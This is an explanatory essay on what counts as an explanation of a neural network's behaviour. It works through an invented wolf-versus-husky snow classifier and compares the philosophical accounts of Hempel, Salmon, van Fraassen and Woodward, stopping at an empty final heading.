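# What Counts as an Explanation of a Neural Network's Behaviour

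## How a trained network produces an output, and what researchers can look at

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "wolf", through a long series of multiplications and additions. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in those multiplications by adjusting them on examples until the outputs are mostly right. The people who build a network therefore know how they trained it but often have little idea why it gives the answers it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

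Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to close this gap. It produces pictures, heat maps, wiring diagrams and simplified models, which researchers commonly offer as explanations of why a network behaved as it did. Whether they are explanations, and of what, depends partly on what an explanation has to provide, which is a philosophical question. It also depends on what happens inside a network, and understanding the basics of that requires only school arithmetic and one curve.

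### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A network consists of many small units, also called neurons. The name comes from a simplified model of the nerve cell that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, but modern work on language no longer draws on the biology (Jurafsky and Martin 2024, *Neural Networks*).

A single unit does very little. It receives some numbers, multiplies each of them by a *weight*, and adds up the products. To the sum it adds one more number, the *bias*, which is the same for every input. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the total is

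z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The unit then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to this total, and the result is the unit's *activation*. One common activation function is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the result can serve as a probability. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, a large positive total becomes a value close to 1, and a large negative total becomes a value close to 0.

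*Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example of a unit of this sort that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One of its six inputs is the number of positive words in the review, with a weight of 2.5. Another is the number of negative words, with a weight of −5.0, so each negative word lowers the total twice as much as a positive word raises it. For a review with three positive words, two negative words and certain values of the other four inputs, the total is 0.833, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

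When the curve is a sigmoid, the total z, or score, is the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a score of about 2.3, and adding a fixed amount to the score multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Statisticians call this arrangement logistic regression, and Bunescu's *Feed-Forward Neural Networks* equates a logistic neuron with a logistic regression.

Larger networks stack such units in layers. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the output. Running an input through all the layers in order is called the *forward pass*. The weights stay fixed during the forward pass, but the activations depend on the input, such as a particular photograph or sentence.

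The language models behind chatbots follow the same plan but are much larger. They output a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most are transformers, which alternate two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of ordinary units process the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, from which later layers take their input.

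### How training sets the weights

Training needs examples with known correct answers and a measure of how wrong the network currently is, called the *loss*. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The film-review unit gave "positive" a probability of 0.70. If the review was positive, the loss is 0.36. If it was negative, the correct label had a probability of only 0.30, and the loss is 1.2. The loss would be zero if the network gave the correct label a probability of 1, and infinite if it gave that label a probability of 0.

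*Gradient descent* is the procedure that lowers the loss. For every weight, calculus gives a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little and the others stayed put. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. The procedure moves each weight a small step against its slope, computes the slopes afresh, and repeats, in large networks for a very long time. The size of the steps depends on a setting called the learning rate. For a single sigmoid unit the slope for one example is very simple:

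slope = (output − correct label) × input.

If the output is too low, training increases the weights on the inputs that were present and leaves the weights on inputs that were zero unchanged. In a network with several layers, the formula is longer but the principle is the same, and the computation works backwards from the output layer to the first.

The loss of a single unit is shaped like a bowl with at most one lowest point, so gradient descent with suitable steps heads toward the same place from any starting values. Jurafsky and Martin contrast this with networks of several layers, whose loss can have many local minima and whose weights start from small random numbers. As a result, two training runs on the same data can end with different weights.

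The training procedure does not specify what any weight is for. Developers choose the examples, the loss, the layout of the network and the learning rate, but they do not design the mechanisms that training produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also starts from this point.

### The snow classifier

A network small enough to know completely is useful for testing claims about explanation. The snow classifier is an invented example, a single sigmoid unit that tells wolves from huskies. The choice of animals comes from a real experiment that used photographs of them.

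The unit's training set holds 1,000 pictures of wolves and 1,000 pictures of huskies. Snow lies on the ground in 96% of the wolf pictures and 4% of the husky pictures. A long muzzle appears in 70% of the wolf pictures and 30% of the husky pictures. Within each class the two features are independent, so a wolf on snow is no more likely to have a long muzzle than a wolf on grass. The unit has two inputs, *snow* and *muzzle*, each set to 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The correct label is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a husky.

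Training starts with both weights and the bias at zero, so every picture gets a probability of 0.5. On snow there are 960 wolves, for which 0.5 is too low, and 40 huskies, for which it is too high. Averaged over all 2,000 pictures, the slope for the snow weight is (−0.5 × 960 + 0.5 × 40) / 2,000 = −0.23. For the muzzle weight the same sum, with 700 wolves and 300 huskies, gives −0.10. For the bias it gives 0, because the classes are equally large. With a learning rate of 1, the first step therefore takes the snow weight to 0.23 and the muzzle weight to 0.10 and leaves the bias alone. Snow is already ahead. Many steps later the slopes have shrunk to zero, and the unit computes

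score = 6.36·snow + 1.69·muzzle − 4.03.

This is unregularised logistic regression, which means that the loss contains no penalty for large weights and the weights can go wherever the data take them. The average loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.155. Only four kinds of picture exist in this small world (the scores below come from the unrounded weights):

| Kind of picture | Wolves | Huskies | Score | Probability of "wolf" |
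|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long muzzle, snow | 672 | 12 | 4.03 | 0.982 |
| Short muzzle, snow | 288 | 28 | 2.33 | 0.911 |
| Long muzzle, no snow | 28 | 288 | −2.33 | 0.089 |
| Short muzzle, no snow | 12 | 672 | −4.03 | 0.018 |

In each row the probability equals the share of wolves among the training pictures of that kind. Of the 316 short-muzzled animals on snow, 288 are wolves, a share of 0.911. Of the 684 off snow, 12 are wolves, a share of 0.018. Three adjustable numbers would not normally match four proportions exactly, but they do here because the features are independent within each class.

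The weights are easier to read as odds. A picture with neither snow nor a long muzzle has odds of 1 to 56 of showing a wolf. A long muzzle multiplies the odds by about 5.4, and snow multiplies them by 576. If the classifier outputs "wolf" whenever the probability is above 0.5, the muzzle never changes the output. The classifier labels every animal on snow a wolf and every other animal a husky. This is correct for 96% of the training pictures, and the 80 errors are the 40 huskies on snow and the 40 wolves off it.

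The example is easier to interpret than a real image classifier because it describes each photograph with two named features. A real network receives pixels and has to form its own intermediate quantities, and it may not have a single unit that represents snow.

### What researchers can look at

A researcher with full access to a network can, in principle, read every weight, record every activation on any input, and compute the gradient of the output with respect to any of them. They can also overwrite an activation partway through a forward pass and let the rest of the computation run. Barez and colleagues contrast this with the brain, whose states are much harder to access. They also note that users of a deployed system often see only its inputs and outputs. Even with full access, the number of weights is a problem, since a large model has billions of them and none is labelled.

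A *feature visualisation* is an image optimised to make a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. Researchers use it to study what that part responds to.

A *saliency map* is a heat map over one input that marks the parts said to matter most for the output. Many versions use the slope of the output with respect to each pixel.

A *circuit* is a set of connected network parts said to carry out one identifiable computation, such as comparing two numbers. Researchers test a proposed circuit by *ablation*, which means removing or overwriting a part and seeing what changes.

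Researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They hope each feature stands for one recognisable thing, which single units often do not.

*Training data attribution* estimates how the output would differ if particular training examples had been absent or weighted differently. It typically ranks training examples by their influence on the output.

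Unlike the other methods, training data attribution links an output to training examples without describing the computation in between. Barez and colleagues therefore generally do not count it as a method for analysing mechanisms, although they describe research that combines it with such methods. They also describe developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms during training.

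### Two questions about one husky

Suppose someone shows the snow classifier a new photograph of a short-muzzled husky standing on snow. The classifier computes a score of 2.33 and outputs "wolf" with probability 0.911. If the same dog had been standing on a lawn, the probability of "wolf" would have been 0.018. The owner asks why the classifier calls the husky a wolf.

The owner may be asking either of two questions. The *output question* is why this trained network gave this output to this input. It takes the finished classifier as given, and the answer uses the photograph, the three numbers 6.36, 1.69 and −4.03, and the arithmetic that combines them. These are enough to calculate the 0.911 without knowing about the training pictures. The *origin question* is why training produced a network that behaves this way. The answer uses the 2,000 training pictures, the loss and gradient descent,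 from which someone could work out the three numbers without the husky's photograph.

Sharkey and colleagues draw a different distinction that can be confused with this one. They separate the question of why a model made a particular decision from the question of how it solves a general class of problems. For the snow classifier, the first question is why it classified one husky as it did, and the second is how it sorts wolves from huskies in general. Both questions concern the finished network, so neither is the origin question.

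Interpretability researchers use visualisations, heat maps, circuits and simplified models of a trained network to answer questions about why it behaves as it does. Critics object that these only describe what the network does, and that the reason it came to do so lies in its training. The two sides disagree about whether an account of the trained network can itself answer a why-question, or only raises the further question of why training produced that network.

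## What makes something an answer to a why-question

A statement can be accurate, detailed and well supported without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide to birds. The guide may describe a species' appearance perfectly, but that description does not explain how the bird develops or why it behaves as it does. Critics of interpretability similarly complain that heat maps and circuits describe a network without explaining it. Judging this complaint requires knowing what the bird guide lacks, and philosophers have proposed several answers since the 1940s.

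Their theories concern explanations of why something happened or why some regularity holds. They don't cover other uses of the word "explain", such as explaining what a word means or how to bake a pie.

### Derivation from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, started the modern debate by asking what it takes to answer "why?" rather than only "what?". In one of their examples, the mercury in a thermometer dipped into hot water first drops and then rises. It drops because the glass heats first and expands, leaving more room inside. It rises because the heat then reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass. This explanation combines facts about the particular case (a glass tube, partly full of mercury, in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury conduct heat and expand. The facts and laws together entail that the mercury will drop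 and then rise.

Hempel and Oppenheim call the sentence that describes the event the *explanandum*, and the sentences that account for it the *explanans*. They require that

- the explanandum follows logically from the explanans;
- the explanans contains general laws, and the derivation fails without them;
- observation or experiment could, at least in principle, test the explanans;
- the explanans is true.

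This is the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, law. It requires the statements in an explanation to be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that good evidence support them, but decided against it because an account would then be a correct explanation while the evidence favoured it and stop being one when the evidence changed. They preferred to say that such an account had never been correct.

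The condition about laws excludes coincidences. If every member of a school board happens to be bald, one can deduce that Horace, a member, is bald, but his membership does not explain his baldness. Hempel never found a definition that separates laws from accidental truths of this kind, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no later proposal has been generally accepted.

Because the explanandum follows from the explanans, anyone who had known the explanans in time could have predicted the event. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that an account is incomplete if it could not have served as a prediction, as when someone says that a car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed. Michael Scriven, an early critic, thought this requirement too strict. He held that "the impact of my knee on the desk caused the inkwell to tip over" is a perfectly good explanation, although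 it contains no law and is not an argument. Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused" here tacitly claims that some law connects the impact with the inkwell's tipping over.

Many laws give only probabilities, so Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, distinguished an inductive kind of explanation from the deductive kind. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, compares Hempel's examples of the two kinds. A crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts do so. John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he had penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin. The premises make Jones's recovery highly probable but not certain, and this inductive-statistical model requires high probability. Oddly, this implies that if penicillin cured only one patient in five,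 it could never explain a recovery.

On both models, to explain an event is to show that one should have expected it. The standard counterexamples are cases in which someone can show this and still explain nothing.

### Shadows and hexed salt

A flagpole 10 metres high casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. The length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, because light travels in straight lines. One can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle, and this explains the length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, using the same law and true premises, but hardly anyone would accept the shadow as the reason for the pole's height.

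Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, credits the example to Sylvain Bromberger and lists others like it. One may be able to deduce a storm from a sharp drop in a barometer, but the drop does not explain the storm, since the state of the atmosphere causes both. An astronomer can deduce an eclipse from the positions of the sun, earth and moon at some later time, but those positions do not explain the eclipse. Salmon holds that causes explain their effects and not the other way round. Hempel knew of the problem and considered requiring that the conditions in an explanation come before the event, but he declined to add this requirement and denied that all explanations are causal.

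The same reversal is possible with the snow classifier. It gives each of its four kinds of picture a different probability, so one can deduce from an output of 0.911 that the photograph shows snow and a short muzzle, but the output does not explain why the snow is there.

Henry Kyburg found a different fault. In his example, a witch hexes some table salt by touching it with a wand. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so one can deduce that this sample will dissolve, but the hex has nothing to do with it. In Salmon's version, John Jones regularly takes birth-control pills, and no man who does so gets pregnant, so one can deduce that Jones won't. Both arguments are valid and have true premises, but Salmon observed that an irrelevant premise ruins an explanation even though it does no harm to an argument.

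Salmon first tried to define relevance by probability. Within a class A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

Birth control pills are relevant to whether a woman becomes pregnant but not to whether a man does, because his probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them. Salmon dropped Hempel's requirement that an explanation make the outcome highly probable. On his view, an explanation consists of all the factors that raise or lower the probability of the outcome, so an unlikely recovery can be explained as well as a likely one. Salmon accepted that the same facts would therefore explain a patient's recovery if the patient recovered, and the failure to recover if not.

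Different causal structures can produce the same probabilities, so probabilities alone can't determine what explains an event. For example, A, B and C are statistically relevant to one another in the same way whether B causes both A and C, or A causes B and B causes C. Salmon later abandoned the purely statistical definition and argued that an explanation traces the causal processes that lead up to an event.

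### Explanations as answers

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, thought that his predecessors had gone wrong at the start by looking for a relation between a theory and a fact. He adds a third element, the context in which someone asks. An explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the same words can express several questions. He represents a why-question as

Q = ⟨Pₖ, X, R⟩.

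Pₖ is the *topic*, the fact the questioner wants explained. X is the *contrast class*, which contains the topic and the alternatives the questioner has in mind. R is the *relevance relation*, which specifies what sort of reason the questioner wants.

The question why a conductor in a power station is warped can have different contrast classes. The questioner may wonder why this conductor warped rather than that one, or why it warped rather than kept its shape. The question can also have different relevance relations, since the questioner may want the events that led up to the warping, a standing condition such as a strong magnetic field, or the function that the warped shape serves in the power station. Similarly, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" both answer the question why blood circulates.

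A direct answer has the form "Pₖ in contrast to the rest of X because A". Anyone who gives it claims that the topic Pₖ is true, that the other members of the contrast class X are false, that A is true, and that A bears the relation R to the topic and its contrast class. For van Fraassen, the word "because" expresses only this last claim. If someone asks him why he got up at seven, "because the milkman's clatter woke me" is an answer if the person wants to know what events led up to it. If the person wants a motive, the clatter doesn't answer the question, and he would have to say that he had no reason.

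Some why-questions should be rejected. On van Fraassen's account, a why-question arises only if the accepted background knowledge implies that its topic is true and the alternatives are false, and does not imply that there is no answer. Salmon's *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* gives the example of asking why someone murdered the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, a question that does not arise for people who know only that Hoffa disappeared. The question why the snow classifier mistook a husky's ears for a wolf's does not arise either, because the classifier has no input for ears.

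Van Fraassen is less confident about how to rank answers. An answer does better if it is more probable given background knowledge, if it favours the topic more strongly over the alternatives, and if no rival answer beats it on these counts or makes it irrelevant. An answer favours the topic when it shifts probability towards the topic and away from the alternatives. This calculation has to set aside the knowledge that the topic is true, because otherwise the topic's probability would already be 1 and nothing could raise it. Van Fraassen admits that neither he nor anyone else can say much about what else to set aside.

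An answer can change the probability of the topic without favouring it. The fact that someone sprayed a plant with defoliant changes the probability that the plant survives, but it is a poor answer to why the plant is alive. An answer can also favour a topic while making it less probable. To adapt an example of van Fraassen's, suppose ten outcomes out of a thousand each have a probability of 0.099. An answer that lowers one of them to 0.09 and leaves all the others below 0.001 clearly favours that one.

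Comparing an answer with its rivals involves *screening off*. P screens off A from B if the probability of B given both P and A is the same as the probability of B given P alone. Suppose a university admits a smaller share of women than of men, but each department admits both at about the same rate, and women tend to apply to departments that reject more people. Once we know that Janet applied in history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances, even though the overall admission rates make it seem to help explain why the university rejected her.

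Suppose the snow classifier outputs "wolf" for a picture of a wolf on snow. The answer "because there is snow" screens off the answer "because the animal is a wolf", since on snow the classifier outputs "wolf" whatever the animal is. Considered alone, the second answer looks good across the training pictures, because the classifier labels 96% of the wolf pictures "wolf", compared with half of all pictures.

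Van Fraassen warns against rejecting an answer simply because another screens it off. In a deterministic process, where each state fixes the next, any earlier state can explain the present one. For every such answer, another equally good answer screens it off. He concludes only that if one answer screens off another, and not the other way round, the first is better in some respect.

### The tower, and the objection that anything goes

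Van Fraassen applies his theory to the flagpole through a story. A guest at a French country house complains that the long shadow of a tower spoils the terrace. The host, a Chevalier, explains the shadow by the tower's height. He built the tower in 1930 to commemorate a visit by Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. That night a maid gives the guest a different account. She says the tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed another maid, whom he had loved madly. He made it high enough that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love.

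In the maid's account, the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower. Van Fraassen takes this to show that the context of the question determines the direction of explanation. The length of a shadow does not usually explain the height of a flagpole, because people who ask about the height are not usually asking what shadow someone wanted the flagpole to cast.

Kitcher and Salmon reply that the Chevalier's desire for a shadow of that length explains the tower's height, and that he had this desire before the tower existed. The reply seems right. If the builders had made a mistake and the shadow had always stopped a metre short of the terrace, his desire would still explain the tower's height.

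Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, also object more generally that van Fraassen places no restriction on the relevance relation, R. Salmon illustrates this with the question why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. The contrast class contains the other days of that year and Kennedy's survival beyond it. R is astral influence, and A is a true description of the positions of the stars and planets at Kennedy's birth. Suppose an astrologer has a theory from which Kennedy's death on that day follows. The answer then fully meets all of van Fraassen's criteria, because it is true, it favours the topic as strongly as possible, and no rival does better.

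Formally, a relation is a set of ordered pairs, so for any true statement and any topic, one can define a relation that holds only between those two. If any relation can serve as the relevance relation, the statement then counts as relevant to the topic. The day of the week on which someone photographed the husky would then explain why the classifier called it a wolf.

Van Fraassen writes that a factor must be scientifically relevant to be relevant to an explanation, but his formal theory contains no such condition. Kitcher and Salmon argue that he cannot simply add one, because he would then have to grant that theories can have an objective virtue besides fitting the observations, which he denies. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, defends van Fraassen and argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

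The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar defence, that accepted science already rules out astral influence. The defence may work, but it reduces the theory to the claim that an explanation is whatever uses relations that scientists currently accept. That claim gives little guidance when scientists agree that a model is accurate but disagree about whether it explains anything, as they do in much of the dispute over interpretability.

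Van Fraassen's account of the question survives the objection better than his account of the answer. It is uncontroversial that people's interests decide which question they are asking, and Hempel could have accepted it. The dispute is about whether interests also decide what answers a question once someone has fully specified it. (Whether the audience can understand the answer is a separate matter again.)

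### What would have been different

James Woodward proposes a relevance relation that does not depend on who asks the question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), his view is that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a change to C that can affect E only through C, as in a randomised experiment. An explanation of E then consists of the actual value of C and a generalisation linking C to E, which must show how E would have differed if C had been different. Woodward calls the questions that the generalisation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

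For example, the strength of the electric field around a long straight wire with an evenly spread charge is

E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire, and ε₀ a constant. The formula comes from Coulomb's law and the shape of the wire. It shows that twice the charge would double the field and that twice the distance would halve it. With the same law one can also work out the field of a wire bent into a loop. The colour of the wire has no place in the explanation, because painting the wire would not change the field.

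This requirement deals with both counterexamples. The salt would have dissolved without the hex. A longer pole would have cast a longer shadow, but altering the shadow with a second lamp would not make the pole taller.

A *difference-maker* is a factor whose change would have changed the thing being explained, so whether a factor counts as one depends on what is being explained. For the short-muzzled husky, the snow makes a difference to the label. A long muzzle would have raised the probability of "wolf" from 0.911 to 0.982 without changing the label, so the muzzle makes a difference only to the probability.

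For Woodward, a generalisation can explain without being a law, as long as it holds under some interventions. The rule that a spring pulls back in proportion to its extension can explain the spring's behaviour, even though the rule fails once someone stretches the spring too far. An explanation is deeper when it answers more questions about what the outcome depends on. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body near the ground, but Newton's law of gravitation is deeper because it also shows how the fall would differ if the earth had another mass or the body were much farther away.

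On Woodward's account, an explanation does not become deeper just by applying to more systems. If biologists explain how a neural circuit works in one kind of animal and then find the same circuit in many others, their explanation covers more animals but reveals nothing new about what the circuit's behaviour depends on in the first kind.

Laura Franklin-Hall, Brad Weslake and some other critics object that the most detailed description will always answer the most what-if questions, so Woodward would have to prefer explanations from physics to those from every other science. Part of a reply is that coarse facts can screen off fine ones. Given the temperature and pressure of a gas, facts about its individual molecules make almost no further difference to its large-scale behaviour.

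The philosophers often called the new mechanists require more of an explanation than a dependence between inputs and outputs. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as entities that engage in activities, such as pushing or attracting, and mechanists generally add that the parts are organised so that they jointly produce the behaviour. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. By contrast, the mechanistic explanation of a nerve impulse describes the cell membrane, its channels, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close.

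The table of the snow classifier's four probabilities shows how the two demands differ. It gives the output the classifier would have produced for any other picture, so it has some explanatory value by Woodward's standard. But it leaves out the weights, the bias and the sum, so no one could use it to work out what would happen if an engineer set the snow weight to zero and left the rest alone. (The husky's probability of "wolf" would drop to 0.018.) Someone who knows the parts and their organisation can therefore answer more what-if questions, which may be a good part of the value of knowing them.

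Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Craver calls the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it left out how molecules open and close ion channels. Robert Batterman, Collin Rice and others answer that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

Some explanations may not be causal. Marc Lange's example is that nobody can divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children, because 23 is not divisible by 3. No intervention could change that fact. Michael Strevens, however, holds that all explanation conveys information about causes. The dispute is open, but it matters less for a network's output on a single photograph, where researchers can change the inputs and the weights and see what happens.

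### Wolf rather than husky

*Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) reviews the literature on contrast in why-questions, with artificial intelligence in mind. A journalist reportedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that the money was there. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel pointed out that this explains why Sutton robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all.

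A contrast also makes a question easier to answer, because it removes everything that the two cases share. A full account of why a barn burned down includes the oxygen and the dry hay, but other barns have those too, and most people want to hear about the lit cigarette. Peter Lipton turned this into a rule, the *difference condition*, under which an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller applies the idea to image classifiers. A bird's beak and feathers don't explain why a program classified it as a crow rather than a magpie, since magpies have them too.

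Dennis Temple argued that contrasts don't create a special kind of question. He held that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary why-question about a compound fact. Lipton replied that the compound question requires too much, because a complete answer would have to explain not-Q and also explain P in full, including the role of oxygen.

Miller also distinguishes two kinds of contrast. The alternative may be imaginary, as when someone asks why a program gave this output rather than the one they expected, or it may be a second event that also happened, in which case the question is why the two differed. One can ask either kind of question about the short-muzzled husky on snow.

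Suppose the owner asks why the classifier output "wolf" rather than "husky", and takes the classifier as given. The snow answers this question because it distinguishes the actual case from the imagined one, whereas the weights and the bias are the same in both. The short muzzle does not answer it, but does answer the finer question of why the probability was 0.911 rather than 0.982.

Now suppose the owner asks why this model output "wolf" when another one, trained on other pictures, output "husky". The other training set is the same except that snow lies in half of the wolf pictures and half of the husky pictures, still independently of the muzzle. Training then gives a snow weight of 0, a muzzle weight of 1.69 as before, and a bias of −0.85. For the husky on snow, this second model computes a 0.30 probability of "wolf".

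The snow in the photograph cannot explain the disagreement, because both models received the same photograph. The models differ in their snow weight and bias, and those differ because snow appeared with each animal at different rates in the two models' training pictures. The contrast between the models does not settle how far back a good answer must go. It may stop at the weights if the questioner wants a nearby cause, but it must go back to the training pictures if they want a historical one.

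### Five tests

The philosophers disagree on many points, but their work supplies five tests for any proposed explanation of a network's behaviour.

- Truth: the statements in the answer are true. Hempel and Oppenheim insist on this, and van Fraassen builds it into his definition of a direct answer. Strevens tolerates falsehoods about factors that make no difference.
- Relevance: the answer cites difference-makers and leaves out idle premises such as the hex. Hardly anyone objects to this in principle. Salmon and Woodward look for relevance in the world, whereas van Fraassen lets the context determine it.
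- Contrast: the answer cites something that separates the actual outcome from the alternative in question. Van Fraassen, Garfinkel and Lipton treat this as essential. Temple thinks that an ordinary why-question can do the same work.
- Direction: the answer goes from what the outcome depends on to the outcome, as from the pole to its shadow. Salmon takes this to be the direction from cause to effect, van Fraassen attributes it to context, and Lange allows cases without causes.
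- Reach to new cases: the answer shows what would have happened under other conditions. Woodward requires this, and Hempel and Oppenheim require something close to it when they ask that an explanation could have served as a prediction. Scriven accepts explanations that state no generalisation, and many mechanists would also want to know the parts and how they work together.

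## Whether a complete calculation of the output explains it

The snow classifier's output for the husky, 0.911, can be calculated from two facts about the photograph and three numbers. Larger networks need far more arithmetic, but anyone who has the weights and the input can still calculate the output. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that such a calculation is an explanation by the standards philosophers of science have used since Hempel. If that is right, neural networks have always been explainable, and people only have trouble understanding the explanations.

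They argue against a line of thought common in medical AI, which holds that accurate networks have to be complex, that complex networks are less explainable, and that nobody can judge whether to trust a system without an explanation. This implies that doctors are least able to judge whether to trust the most accurate systems, although accuracy ought to count in a system's favour.

### Four explanations of a mammogram classifier

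Their example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to judge the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. The researchers trained the 18-layer network on 41,479 images. In tests it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time when sorting tissue into four categories, and 87% when separating only dense from non-dense tissue. In clinical use the figures were 90% and 94%.

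Erasmus and colleagues apply four philosophical models of explanation to this network. They use Hempel's deductive-nomological model for a single classification. The premises list every weight, the layout of the connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns the most probable class. The classification follows from these premises.

They use Hempel's inductive-statistical model to explain the network's accuracy. The details of the training procedure serve as statistical laws, and the nature of the training images serves as the particular facts. Together, these should make accurate outputs probable.

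On Salmon's later account, we explain an event by describing the causal processes and interactions that lead up to it. Here the processes are the input of the image and the operations of each layer, and the interactions are the signals that pass between units. The new mechanists explain by describing entities and activities. Here the entities are the units and layers, and the activities are their signalling. A mechanistic description could include the computer's circuits, but Erasmus and colleagues see no need for that unless the classification turns out to depend on something in them.

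So Erasmus and colleagues explain single classifications by the weights and overall accuracy by the training, which is reasonable because these are different facts. But their explanation of accuracy is much less complete. For the snow classifier, the missing steps can be supplied. Training on pictures in which snow nearly always appears with wolves makes the snow decide the label, so about 96% of new pictures from the same source will get the right label. Erasmus and colleagues state no law that leads from the mammograms and the training procedure to 87%. The training also can't explain why agreement with experts was higher in the clinic than in the tests, since the same training preceded both.

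### Why more detail should not matter

The central claim of Erasmus and colleagues, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that making an explanation more complex does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. Suppose a law and some facts entail that a steel bearing will roll across a table towards a magnet. If we replace the law with a dozen more detailed laws that jointly entail it, and add the friction of the table and the distance of the magnet, the conclusion still follows, so the longer account is still a deductive-nomological explanation. Similarly, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues accept that this means counting many bad explanations as explanations.

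On their view, complexity does damage understanding. They point out that recent philosophers of understanding mostly agree that to understand something, a person must have an explanation of it and also stand in some further relation to that explanation, such as grasping it. A person can therefore have an explanation without understanding it, as students often do.

They therefore define interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". The result is another explanation. An interpreter might replace an obscure variable *v* with "radiologically white tissue", or restrict the explanation to fewer cases. For example, if a network outputs the absolute value of its input, the rule "the output equals the input" is enough for positive numbers. An interpreter may also approximate the network with a simpler model. For the husky's label, a suitable interpretation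 of the snow classifier's formula is that it labels every animal on snow a wolf.

### Whether the weights can count as a law

Hempel and Oppenheim required every explanation to include a general law. The snow classifier's formula is a strange law, because it holds for only one classifier and only until someone retrains it. But it still differs from a coincidence, such as everyone on Horace's school board being bald. A man with a full head of hair would not have gone bald by joining the board, whereas the formula would still have held if the classifier had been given a photo of a dog on a lawn.

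One could instead treat the weights as particular facts, like the snow in the photograph, and look for the laws elsewhere. The candidates are the rules of arithmetic, which are not laws about the world, and the physics of the computer, which the calculation does not mention. Erasmus and colleagues refer to "law-like" premises but do not discuss the question further.

This would be a gap for Hempel but not for Woodward, who does not require laws. The classifier's formula holds for every picture one could give it, which is more than Woodward asks of a generalisation. He therefore offers a better defence of the calculation than Hempel does. Erasmus and colleagues are reluctant to use this defence because they think Woodward's preference for deeper and more satisfying explanations brings in considerations irrelevant to whether something is explainable.

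### Idle numbers

The calculation has more trouble with relevance. The husky has a short muzzle, so its score is

6.36 × 1 + 1.69 × 0 − 4.03 = 2.33.

The muzzle weight could have been 0 or 500 and the output would have been the same. If the owner asks only about the label, the exact snow weight is also unnecessary, since any value above 4.03 would have given a positive score and the label "wolf". Calculations for large networks contain far more of this irrelevant detail. Many of these networks use an activation function that outputs zero whenever a unit's total is negative, so a complete calculation for one image includes a great many multiplications by zero. It also includes multiplications whose results are too small to affect the label.

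Kyburg's example of hexed salt was meant to show that irrelevant premises ruin an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that adding a remark about the hex to a good explanation of why salt dissolves leaves it a much worse explanation, but still an explanation. The claim that all and only hexed salt dissolves, however, would explain nothing, because it is false. Erasmus and colleagues add that the complexity of accurate networks isn't irrelevant in the way that the hex is.

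This reply does not address Kyburg's own case, where the argument's only law, that all hexed salt dissolves, is true. The reply works better for networks, because a complete calculation includes the relevant numbers along with the irrelevant ones. But it does not separate them, and some numbers are irrelevant to any given output, as the muzzle weight is here. The calculation contains what is needed to explain why the classifier output "wolf" rather than "husky", but someone still has to pick it out.

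### The giant composite function

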